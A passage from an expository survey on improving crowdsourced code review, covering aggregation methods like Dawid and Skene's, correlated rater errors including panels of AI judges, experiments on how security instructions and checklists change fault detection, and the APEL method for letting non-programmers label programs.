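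*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) points out that EM finds only a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve, so different starting guesses can lead to different solutions. A mirror-image solution, which labels every faulty fragment sound and every sound one faulty, fits the answers equally well. Avoiding it requires assuming that at least some raters are better than chance. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) does this by starting every rater with an accuracy between 50% and 100%.

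For code review, the bigger obstacle is having too little data about each rater. Workers in the Java experiment gave about five answers each, and only about one of those concerned a fault, which is too few to estimate a worker's hit rate. If only 1% of fragments were faulty, a rater would have to answer about 1,000 questions to see ten faults.

### Gold questions

Requesters can get around this shortage by mixing in gold questions, whose answers they already know. For code, a requester could take fragments that an expert has checked and plant faults in some of them, say by changing ">=" to ">". Once a rater has answered enough of these, the requester can measure both rates directly. An entry test also measures skill, but Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) note in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that people who pass may not keep trying.

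The results can serve as a worker-quality filter, as weights, or as a starting point for Dawid and Skene's method. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples in the third way, to set the initial error rates of two AI classifiers.

Estimating one rater's accuracy takes many gold questions. If a rater finds six of ten planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate runs from 26% to 88%. The crowd's average rates are easier to measure. The choice of planted faults also matters, because a rater who reliably spots a wrong comparison sign may still overlook a missing condition.

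Known error rates can also give an estimate of how many faults a batch contains, though not where they are, and this does not require independence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that a rater's expected share of "yes" answers equals the false-alarm rate plus the true share of faults times the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Solving for the true share of faults gives the estimate, which works badly when faults are rare. In the example with 1,000 fragments, ten faults raise the expected share of "yes" answers from 20% to 20.4%. If the real false-alarm rate were 21% instead of 20%, the estimate would be about 35 faults instead of 10.

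### How many answers to buy

Karger and colleagues worked out how many more answers each question needs as a crowd becomes less reliable. They measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)², where p is a worker's probability of answering correctly. If every worker is right 70% of the time, q is 0.16. In their simplest model, a worker is either a "hammer", who is always right, or a "spammer", who answers at random, and q is the share of hammers.

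To reach a given error rate, their method needs a number of answers per question proportional to 1/q, where q is quality, while majority voting needs a number proportional to 1/q² in the worst case. So if quality halves, their method needs twice as many answers and majority voting up to four times as many. Like Dawid and Skene's method, theirs alternates between estimating the answers and estimating how reliable the workers are, but it is not sensitive to the starting guess.

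Every method needs some repeat answers. Even if three workers in ten are hammers and the requester knows which ones, some questions will reach only spammers, and the requester can only guess on those. Getting the error rate down to 5% takes at least seven answers per question, and getting it down to 1% takes at least eleven. An error rate of 1% would still mean ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 fragments, as many as there were faults in the example above.

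Estimating worker quality also helps only if each worker answers enough questions. Under Karger and colleagues' condition, if each question gets five answers and each worker answers three questions, the crowd's quality, q, must exceed about 0.35 before their method can beat a plain majority. They tested the method on 50 colour-comparison tasks with 28 Mechanical Turk workers. The crowd's q was about 0.175, and the method overtook majority voting at around eight answers per question.

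A requester can save money by asking more people only when the first few disagree. With a false-alarm rate of 0.2, stopping as soon as three raters agree gives the same verdict as a majority of five, but the requester pays for an average of 3.6 answers per sound fragment instead of 5. Karger and colleagues proved that, for the worst kind of crowd and with workers who never return, such adaptive schemes can lower the cost by at most a constant factor. In Sheng and colleagues' simulations, choosing which items to label again worked better than repeating every item equally often.

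### When the majority is wrong

All of these methods do poorly when most raters get a question wrong and only a few know better. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule for such cases. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will say "yes". The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

In one example, people answered whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicted how others would answer. Most said "yes", because they knew it as a large and historic city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said "no" probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share was lower. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than predicted, so it correctly chose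 "no". Weighting answers by confidence did not help, because both groups were about equally confident.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but by only 14% in the general knowledge study, the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers. Most predictions in that study were between 40% and 60%, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

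Judging art prices is the closest parallel to finding rare faults. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. Each professional leans towards a low price because expensive works are known to be rare, and the vote counts this shared knowledge many times. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

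Something similar might have corrected the result for J6, if the few workers who noticed the missing condition also expected others to miss it. This appears not to have been tested on code, and it would be difficult where faults are rare. Suppose 30% of raters notice a certain kind of fault, 5% raise a false alarm on sound code, and all raters know these figures and that 1% of fragments are faulty. On average, they will predict just over 5% "yes" answers. Two "yes" answers from twenty raters, or 10%, would exceed that prediction and flag the fragment. This would catch 99% of such faults, but it would also flag 26% of sound fragments. A larger crowd would reduce the false alarms but cost more. The rule also cannot supply knowledge that no rater has, such as the contents of a price list that the question leaves out.

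### Raters who make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that human coders' errors satisfy it only if they come from slips and inattention, not from biases related to the content. A misleading variable name or ambiguous requirement affects everyone who reads it.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this costs. If every pair of raters' errors has correlation r, the average of k answers varies (1 + (k − 1)r) times as much as it would if the errors were independent. The k raters are therefore worth

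```
k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

independent ones. Twenty raters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 20/4.8, or about four. However many raters there are, the result never exceeds 1/r.

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to tasks that required judging how two short texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent raters, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.17. AI models did worse, as a later section describes. Many of the items were ambiguous, and the correlation for questions about code could be higher or lower.

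The effective number measures how much the vote varies, and it does not directly determine accuracy. Suppose that five of the ten faults in the 1,000 fragments are easy, with a hit rate of 0.8, and five are hard, with a hit rate of 0.4. The average is still 0.6, and the correlation between two raters' answers about faulty fragments is 0.17. A majority of five now finds 6.3 faults instead of 6.8, and a majority of 21 finds 5.9 instead of 8.3. Adding sixteen raters makes the result worse because each rater is more likely than not to miss a hard fault, so a larger vote misses the hard faults more often.

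Shared false alarms also limit how far extra raters can reduce the programmer's workload. Suppose 5% of the sound fragments look wrong to most people and draw a "yes" from 80% of raters, while the rest draw so few that the average share of "yes" answers stays at 0.2. A majority vote of 21 raters, which raised one false alarm when errors were independent, now raises about 50, and using a thousand raters would not lower that number.

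### How shared errors mislead Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters answer independently once the true answer is fixed. It therefore treats unusually frequent agreement between two raters as evidence that both are accurate, and gives them extra weight even if they agree because they share a misunderstanding.

Suppose three of five raters read "65 or over" as "over 65". When a fragment contains the same mistake, those three answer "no", meaning no fault, and the two careful raters answer "yes". The method first estimates that these fragments are probably sound. It then counts the careful raters' correct answers as false alarms and gives their "yes" votes less weight on every fragment. A majority vote would also miss these faults, but it would still give the careful raters' votes full weight on other fragments.

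Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case where knowing every rater's error rates is not enough to combine their answers correctly. Two of the three raters nearly always give the same answer, but in this case they differ. A method that uses the correct error rates but assumes the raters err independently gives one answer a probability of 97%, when its true probability is 4%. The numbers are contrived, since two of the raters are wrong more often than right, but the method's error comes from ignoring the correlation between raters, not from misjudging individual raters.

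The effect is smaller in real data. On one of Kohli's language tasks, nine AI models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote and 70.7% with Dawid and Skene's method. On three other tasks, the method did about as well as voting or slightly better. No dependable method that Kohli tried closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the models' errors were independent, even when the method used the right answers to set the weights. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that would be expected if errors were independent.

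Dawid and Skene's method can also be overconfident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that, on two datasets where people often disagree, the method gave one answer a probability above 99% for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. A requester who relied on these probabilities would find hardly any doubtful fragments to pass on to an expert, even though the raw vote counts would show the disagreement.

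Some newer methods drop the assumption. An older extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, gives each item a difficulty score, so that on a very hard item even a good rater is close to tossing a coin. This accounts for one source of shared errors, but not for faults like J6, on which raters do worse than a coin toss. Balasubramanian and colleagues go further and estimate how strongly each pair of raters tends to answer alike, again without knowing the right answers. They tested this with six AI models on three tasks:

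| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Allowing for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These sizeable gains are in tension with Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't make up for correlated errors, but they don't strictly contradict it because the methods and tasks were different. However, the approach needs plenty of data about each pair. Six models form 15 pairs, and each pair answered between 1,000 and 3,000 items in common. The Java experiment's 497 workers formed more than 123,000 pairs, most of which had no question in common. The method therefore suits a small, fixed panel that answers everything, such as a set of AI models, much better than a crowd of workers who come and go.

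Correlated raters can still be worth combining. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges labelled product data more accurately than any single judge on the panel, even though their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. In Kohli's study, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel, but a requester would need some right answers, for example from gold questions, to identify that model.

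When raters' errors are correlated, making the raters less alike helps more than adding raters. Twenty raters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones. Doubling their number to forty raises this only to 4.5, while halving the correlation among the original twenty raises it to 6.9. Giving raters different instructions might lower the correlation somewhat, if it leads them to look for different faults. Kohli's changes of wording did not change the correlation, but every model received the same new wording.

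## How instructions change what reviewers find

Instructions can make raters differ from one another, and they also affect how likely each rater is to notice a fault. In one experiment, a short instruction raised the share of reviewers who found a security fault from 3% to 46%.

None of the experiments in this section split code into fragments. Most of the reviewers were professional developers who read a whole change or a small application. The evidence therefore shows the effect of framing, but not how framing and splitting work together.

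### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review the same Java change, 160 lines of code that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities:

- The log leak: if the database fails to save a new user, the program copies the whole database command into a log file, including the user's email address and password details.
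- The MD5 fault: the program scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that is so fast to compute that attackers can guess passwords by trying huge numbers of them.

Everyone was told to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, so both faults were silent defects. That makes the task closer to ordinary review than the 2016 Java experiment was, because workers in that experiment saw a failing test.

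The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four sets of instructions. In the security set, they said they were interested in security issues and defined a vulnerability, but did not reveal whether the code contained one.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the MD5 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
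| Review it for security, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Review it for security, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The researchers print 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

With the security instruction, 84 of 117 reviewers (72%) found at least one of the two faults, compared with 8 of 33 (24%) without it. The instruction tripled the share of reviewers who found a fault, which is a very large effect for a few sentences of text. Braz and colleagues summarise the result as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a vulnerability, but eight is the ratio of the odds.

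Most of these reviewers were experienced. Software engineers made up 62% of them, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and forums. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 165 finished it. If people who felt unsure about security were more likely to quit a security review, the hit rates with the instruction would look too high.

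Braz and colleagues report whether each person found the two planted faults, but not how often people objected to sound code. This is a bigger gap for anyone who wants to combine answers. The security instruction may have made reviewers better at telling faulty code from sound code, or just readier to object to anything. The second explanation can't account for everything, because the researchers read the comments and checklist answers to check that reviewers had identified the actual fault. But a reviewer who found both faults and raised eight mistaken objections would still have got full marks.

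### Checklists

A checklist is a set of short questions, so it is the part of this experiment closest to microtasks. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, has a code review checklist with 78 items. Braz and colleagues cut it to 22 questions for a general version and seven for a tailored version, which covered only what was relevant to the code change under review. Reviewers could answer each question with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". Both versions included questions that pointed towards the two planted faults.

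Neither checklist produced a statistically significant improvement over the security instruction alone, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Reviewers with the tailored checklist found the MD5 fault 7 percentage points more often than those with only the instruction (95% confidence interval about −13 to +28 points). For the log leak, the two groups had identical results.

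Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful. One had overlooked what the program was writing to the log, and went back to check after reading the relevant item. Others had already spotted the fault, or read the checklist only after finishing their review. Those who missed the MD5 fault despite having a checklist usually did so because they lacked knowledge. A question that directs people to the password code doesn't help those who believe MD5 is safe, and one person who had noticed the use of MD5 thought it was "a good choice".

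Microtasks might work better than this checklist, which required each reviewer to apply every question to all 160 lines. A microtask would show a rater one question and the few lines it concerns, so the rater could hardly answer without looking at them. The experiment did not test how much difference that would make.

### Attention and knowledge

Reviewers miss some faults because they are looking for something else, and better instructions can correct this. They miss others because they don't know that what they are looking at is wrong, and instructions can correct this only if they include the missing fact.

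After the review, Braz and colleagues showed participants the two faults and asked why they had missed them. For the log leak, the main reasons were:

| Reason for missing the log leak | No security instruction | Security instruction only |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on something other than security | 9 | 1 |
| Overlooked the code | 6 | 6 |
| Lacked knowledge or experience | 4 | 4 |

The instruction nearly eliminated the first reason and left the others unchanged. For the MD5 fault, lack of knowledge was the most common reason both without the instruction (ten mentions) and with it (seven). People gave these reasons after seeing the answer, so the counts are only a rough guide. The one person who found the log leak without any security instruction worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

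An earlier experiment separated the two causes by giving reviewers a second chance. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 participants, most of them working developers, review a Java change for managing employees' vacations. Each person saw one of two versions. Both contained a vulnerability that came from failing to check what a user had entered:

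- SQL injection: the program builds a database command by pasting in an employee ID. Somebody who enters a piece of database code instead of an ID can change what the command does, for example so that it matches every employee.
- A negative quantity: employees can buy extra vacation days, and the program multiplies the number of days by a price. It accepts negative numbers, so an employee who "buys" −5 days receives money instead of paying it.

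The first review did not mention security. The researchers then told reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what type, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Missed both times | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

After the warning, almost half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only about one in eight of those who had missed the negative quantity did. Sixty people missed their fault even though they knew there was one. Nobody reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 people who found their fault after the warning may have done so just because they read the code a second time.

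Braz and colleagues attribute the gap between the two faults to a visible attack scenario. SQL injection is a textbook attack, and the code that permits it has a recognisable shape. But the experiment compared two different faults, not the same fault with and without a description of the attack. It shows that famous faults are easier to find, but provides weaker evidence that adding an attack scenario to a question would help.

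Still, the reasons people gave suggest that a more specific question might have worked for the negative quantity. Only six mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience. Ten blamed a lack of attention, nine had focused on other aspects of the code, and eight had mistaken an unrelated fault for the vulnerability. Most people who can read the code could probably answer the question "What does an employee pay if they enter −5 here?" A program could generate such a question for every number a user can enter, much as the templates in the 2016 experiment produced a question for every condition, so nobody would need to know beforehand where the faults were. Neither experiment by Braz and colleagues tested questions like this.

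Questions can also give reviewers knowledge, but this helps less. The writer of a question could explain that MD5 is unsafe for passwords and ask whether a given line uses it for them. But the writer would already have done most of the work of finding the fault, and a text search for "MD5" would find the line with almost no effort.

Showing people less code does not by itself make them think about the right problem. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review snippets of code that stored passwords. Although the task was obviously sensitive, the freelancers did not focus on security, and almost half wanted to release the insecure code. Prompting half of the participants to consider security significantly raised their awareness of it.

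Splitting does address a different problem, which is that reviewers give less attention to each file when a change is large. If each fragment has its own question, all the files get read. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) analysed 330,343 multi-file changes from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%.

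In the same analysis, however, files with more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later. Reviewers may comment most on the riskiest files, which would hide any benefit of their comments. Even so, reviewed code is not necessarily sound.

### Thirty reviewers of one application

A requester could also have many people review the whole program instead of splitting it up. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, includes such an experiment. The researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application for managing website content. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

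No reviewer found all seven security faults. Effectiveness was low overall and varied greatly between reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted it. All of them knew to look for security faults, but that was not enough to make their reviews effective.

In the 2016 Java experiment, years of experience were also a poor guide to a worker's accuracy. Requesters who filter reviewers by CV may therefore gain very little, at least when all the candidates can program.

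Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, reports that reviewers in this experiment who made more correct reports also tended to make more false ones. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39, which means one number accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. This suggests that some reviewers found more faults partly because they reported more of everything, which is a problem for ranking reviewers by the number of faults they find.

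To tell good reviewers from those who just flag a lot of code, a requester needs both their hit rates and their false-alarm rates. False-alarm rates are hard to measure in open-ended reviews, because a reviewer who leaves no comment on a line may have judged it sound or may never have read it properly. If reviewers are asked whether a particular fragment has a fault, they have to answer "no" explicitly when they see none, so the requester knows how many sound fragments each reviewer has judged and can calculate the rate. Splitting a review into such questions has this advantage even if it doesn't make faults easier to see.

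### Combining votes under different instructions

The table shows how much instructions can matter when a requester combines several answers. It applies the voting formulas from the previous section to the registration experiment's rounded hit rates, without a security instruction and with that instruction alone. The last four columns give the chance that the group flags the fault.

| Fault and instructions | Hit rate | Any 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 5 | Majority of 5 | Any 1 of 20 |
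|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log leak, no security instruction | 3% | 14% | 1% | under 0.1% | 46% |
| Log leak, security instruction | 46% | 95% | 76% | 43% | over 99.9% |
| MD5 fault, no security instruction | 21% | 69% | 28% | 7% | 99% |
| MD5 fault, security instruction | 61% | 99% | 92% | 70% | over 99.9% |

One reviewer with the security instruction is as likely to find the log leak as a group of twenty without it. It would take about a hundred uninstructed reviewers to match five instructed ones. For a requester who pays per answer, improving the question first is much cheaper than buying more answers to a poor one.

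Even with the security instruction, the result depends on how the reviewers' answers are combined. There is a 95% chance that at least one of five reviewers finds the log leak, but only a 43% chance that a majority does. With 21 reviewers, the chance of a majority finding it drops to 36%, because each reviewer is less than 50% likely to find it. A majority vote would usually discard a finding from someone like the bank employee, who knew something that most of the others did not.

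Accepting any single objection avoids that loss but causes more false alarms. The experiment gives no false-alarm rates, so it can't show which rule would be best.

The percentages in the table are also less certain than they look. One of 33 reviewers found the log leak, which is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 0.1% to 16%. Over that range, the chance that at least one of twenty reviewers finds the leak runs from 2% to 97%. The estimate for five instructed reviewers is more certain, at roughly 84% to 99%. These hit rates come from reviews of a 160-line change, so the rates for single fragments could be quite different.

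Finally, the calculation assumes that reviewers err independently. Five colleagues who had the same security training will tend to know the same things and so miss the same faults. If they all missed exactly the same faults, their chance of finding the log leak would be 46%, the same as with one reviewer.

### What it costs to name a fault

Asking raters about one type of fault may lead them to overlook others. The registration experiment can't show whether this happened, because the researchers had removed every other problem they knew of from the code.

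Both versions in the vacation experiment also contained an ordinary programming fault, which 76 of the 146 participants found in the first review. When participants looked again after the warning about a vulnerability, 20 found the vulnerability but nobody reported the ordinary fault. The warning may have narrowed their search, or they may have been unlikely to notice on a second reading what they had missed on the first. Either explanation is possible, because no group looked again without a warning.

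In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) ran an experiment with 85 developers. The researchers wrote two Java changes, each with two faults of one type and one fault of another. Some reviewers saw a comment, presented as an earlier reviewer's, that pointed out one fault of the repeated type, and the others saw no comment. The researchers compared how often each group found the two remaining faults, one of each type.

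In the first change, the comment was about a null value, an empty reference where the program expects real data. Reviewers rarely check a function's inputs for null values because they assume the code calling the function has done so. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input that the program handles wrongly, which reviewers normally look for anyway.

| | With the comment | Without the comment |
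|---|---|---|
| First change: the other null-value fault | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: fault of a different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: the other corner-case fault | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: fault of a different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Naming a fault type helped a great deal when reviewers would not otherwise have considered it, but had no clear effect when they would have considered it anyway. This fits the security results, since many reviewers did not think about security until asked.

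Spadini and colleagues conclude that such comments act as helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other faults. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. In both changes, reviewers who saw the comment found the fault of a different type somewhat less often. The pooled rates were 63% with the comment and 71% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of 11, so the comment could substantially reduce how often reviewers find other types of fault. Even with the observed losses, reviewers who saw the comment found more faults overall. In the first change, they found an average of 1.3 of the two remaining faults, compared with 0.9 for the others.

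The comment also showed reviewers a real example of the fault in the same code, which may have taught some of them what to look for. A question that only mentions null values might help less. Neither Spadini and colleagues nor Braz and colleagues reported data on false alarms.

### Giving each rater a different focus

A requester can reduce the drawbacks of a narrow focus by giving different raters different things to look for. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* tested this with 18 professional developers at the telecommunications company Lucent, repeating their earlier experiment with 48 graduate students. The participants worked in teams of three to find faults in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. The two documents had 42 and 26 known faults, all naturally occurring.

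The researchers compared three methods. Some teams received only a list of fault types and searched however they liked. In others, every member used the same checklist. In the rest, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault.

Teams with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than teams using either of the other methods. Checklists were no better than searching freely, which agrees with the result of the registration experiment. Students with scenarios were better at finding the faults that their scenario targeted and no worse at finding others. This experiment used requirements documents rather than code, but research on code inspections in industry has also found that giving reviewers distinct perspectives works better than giving them all a checklist.

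After reading alone, the teams met to pool their findings. The meetings brought no net improvement, because the new faults people found there were offset by faults that somebody had found alone but the team failed to report. A majority vote can similarly lose a fault that only one rater found. This is a reason to collect each rater's answers separately and to record minority objections.

Suppose a requester collects twenty answers about a fragment that contains the log leak. If all twenty raters get a general question and have a hit rate of 3%, the chance that at least one notices the leak is 46%. The requester could instead split the raters into four groups of five and ask each group about a different type of fault, with one group looking for security problems. If the raters in that group have a hit rate of 46%, the chance that at least one of them notices the leak is 95%.

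The false-alarm rate then determines how many objections it is practical to require before flagging a fragment. If every rater has a false-alarm rate of 5%, flagging a fragment whenever any of the twenty raters objects would flag 64% of sound fragments. Requiring two objections from the same group would lower that to 9%, and the security group would still catch the leak 76% of the time. The 5% is an assumption, and the hit rates come from professionals reviewing whole changes. The example also assumes that one of the four groups has the right focus. If none does, raters will find the fault only if they happen to notice it while looking for something else.

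## Questions that need no reading of code

Most reviewers described so far had to read code to tell whether it was wrong. A requester can avoid this by asking reviewers what a program should do in a particular case. For example, line 5 of the ticket function charges a visitor aged 65 the full 20 euros, and anyone with the price list can say that the ticket should cost 12.

Several raters still need to answer each question about behaviour, because their agreement is the only sign that an answer is right. For some tasks, a computer can check the answer instead.

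| Type of question | Example | What the rater must understand | What supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About code | Lines 5–6 should charge visitors aged 65 or over a price of 12. Is there a fault in these lines? | The code and the price list | Agreement between raters |
| About behaviour | What should a 65-year-old who is not a member pay? | The price list | Agreement between raters |
| Machine-checked | Set the widths of these pipes so that no ball gets stuck. | The rules of a puzzle | A program that checks the solution |

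### How APEL picks its questions

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a system called APEL that lets people choose between database queries they cannot read. A query is a short program, here in the language SQL, that fetches an answer from a database. One request was "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets". A plausible query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones owns only a dog and Alice Smith owns only a cat, the query wrongly returns "Alice". Even an expert could easily miss this mistake in the code, but anyone who sees a table with the two Alices can tell the answer is wrong.

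The system works in five steps:

1. An AI model writes many candidate queries. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex write 4,000 per request, dropped those that did not run, and merged those that gave the same results on 1,000 random databases. They kept the 16 most common groups and used each group's share as its starting probability.
2. Software builds a small database on which the likely candidates return different results.
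3. A rater sees the request, the database and up to six results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
4. The software raises the probability of candidates that return the chosen result and lowers the others.
5. The rater answers up to three questions per request, or fewer if one candidate passes 90%.

Step 4 uses Bayes' theorem:

```
new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the candidate is right
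```

The sign ∝ means the software then scales the results to add up to 1. Candidates that disagree with the rater become less probable but are not ruled out, because raters make mistakes. Zhong and colleagues assumed that a rater knows the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random.

To choose a database in step 2, the software estimates how much uncertainty the rater's answer will remove:

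```
expected gain = H(before) − average of H(after) over the possible answers
H = −(p1 × log2 p1 + p2 × log2 p2 + ...)
```

H is the entropy of the candidates' probabilities p1, p2 and so on. It is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. A database on which every candidate returns the same result has a gain of zero.

The database must also be small enough for a person to work out the answer, so the limit was 30 records, or 15 where possible. The software starts with large random databases, keeps the most informative one, and repeatedly deletes 5% of its records while trying to keep it as informative. In a simulation with a rater who was always right, one small database per request led to the right query 81% of the time, and up to three led to it 91% of the time. The original databases had 33,295 records on average, too many to work through by hand, and using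 one of them per request led to the right query 86% of the time.

### Three versions of the ticket function

Suppose somebody submits the ticket function for review, and an AI model writes more versions from the same price list. Software groups the versions by behaviour, which leaves three candidates. Version A, the submitted one, charges the senior price only from age 66. Version B charges it from 65, as the price list says. Version C also charges it from 65, but gives 12-year-olds the children's price.

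| | Starting probability | Price at 30 | Price at 65 | Price at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Version B | 30% | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Version C | 20% | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Expected gain (bits) | | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The question about a 65-year-old has the highest expected gain, so the rater gets it first. The options are 20 euros, 12 euros and "none of the above". A rater who knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guesses will pick the right option with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and each wrong option with probability 0.1.

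The rater picks 12 euros. This multiplies A's probability by 0.1 and the other two by 0.8, which gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives the new probabilities. The most informative question is now the one about a 12-year-old, and the rater picks 20 euros.

| | Start | After "12 euros" at age 65 | After "20 euros" at age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50% | 11% | 16% |
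| Version B | 30% | 53% | 77% |
| Version C | 20% | 36% | 6% |

The AI model initially gave the submitted version the highest probability, but two answers have made it unlikely. The requester can return it to a programmer with the case of the 65-year-old as a failing test. If a second rater also answers "12 euros" for that visitor, the probability of version B reaches 90%.

A single mistake does limited damage. If the first rater had picked 20 euros, the probability of version A would have risen to 89%, but one answer of "12 euros" from another rater would have restored the starting probabilities.

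Zhong and colleagues used APEL to choose a query from a list. This example extends APEL to flag a submitted program, a use they did not test.

### Eleven students and 240 requests

The researchers tested APEL on 240 requests from SPIDER, a public dataset in which database experts had written a query for each request. They recruited 11 university students who neither had nor were studying for a computer science degree and had never used SQL. These students were much less expert than the workers in the 2016 Java experiment. They watched a 12-minute video and then answered questions about databases averaging eight records. On average, about 2.5 students looked at each request, and each answered 1.84 questions about it.

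The students picked the correct option 72% of the time. The table shows how often each method arrived at the right query.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's favourite candidate | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| APEL with one student | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| APEL with all students' answers | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| SPIDER's experts | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
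| Right query among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

Most of the improvement over Codex came on medium and hard requests. Combining the students' answers gave a result eight percentage points higher than using one student, though some of this gain may come from better weighting. The full method estimated each student's error rate from agreement with the other students and with Codex, much as Dawid and Skene's method does.

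The base pay was $15 for 30 requests, or about 27 cents per answer (at most 45 cents with bonuses). Answers in the Java experiment cost $1.19 each.

The tie with the experts is less impressive than it looks, because both groups were wrong on a quarter of the requests. The experts also worked without AI-written candidates, and SPIDER's creators had favoured short, plausible queries that a model could easily learn. Two of the researchers set the standard of correctness by answering APEL's questions themselves and correcting SPIDER where they disagreed with it. They kept the original query in ambiguous cases, and SPIDER's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, but the standard could still contain errors that APEL's questions did not reveal.

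The researchers corrected 61 of the 240 expert queries this way. Some examples:

- Asked for the youngest person, a query returned only one name when several people shared the lowest age.
- Asked for the number of concerts each singer had given, a query left out singers who had given none.
- Asked how many countries were republics, a query counted "Republic" but not "Federal Republic".

Like line 5 of the ticket function, these queries work on ordinary data and fail in unusual cases. Experts had written them and published them as correct. This suggests that a question about a well-chosen case can reveal faults that people miss when they read the code. However, the researchers found these errors, not the students.

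### Checking a test's expected result

APEL needs several candidate programs, but *CrowdOracles*, a 2013 paper by Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, describes a method that works with one. A tool called EvoSuite runs a Java program and writes tests whose expected results are whatever the program currently returns. For the ticket function, it might write a test whose expected price for a 65-year-old is 20 euros. The faulty function passes this test, but a person who checks the test against the price list can see that the expected price is wrong.

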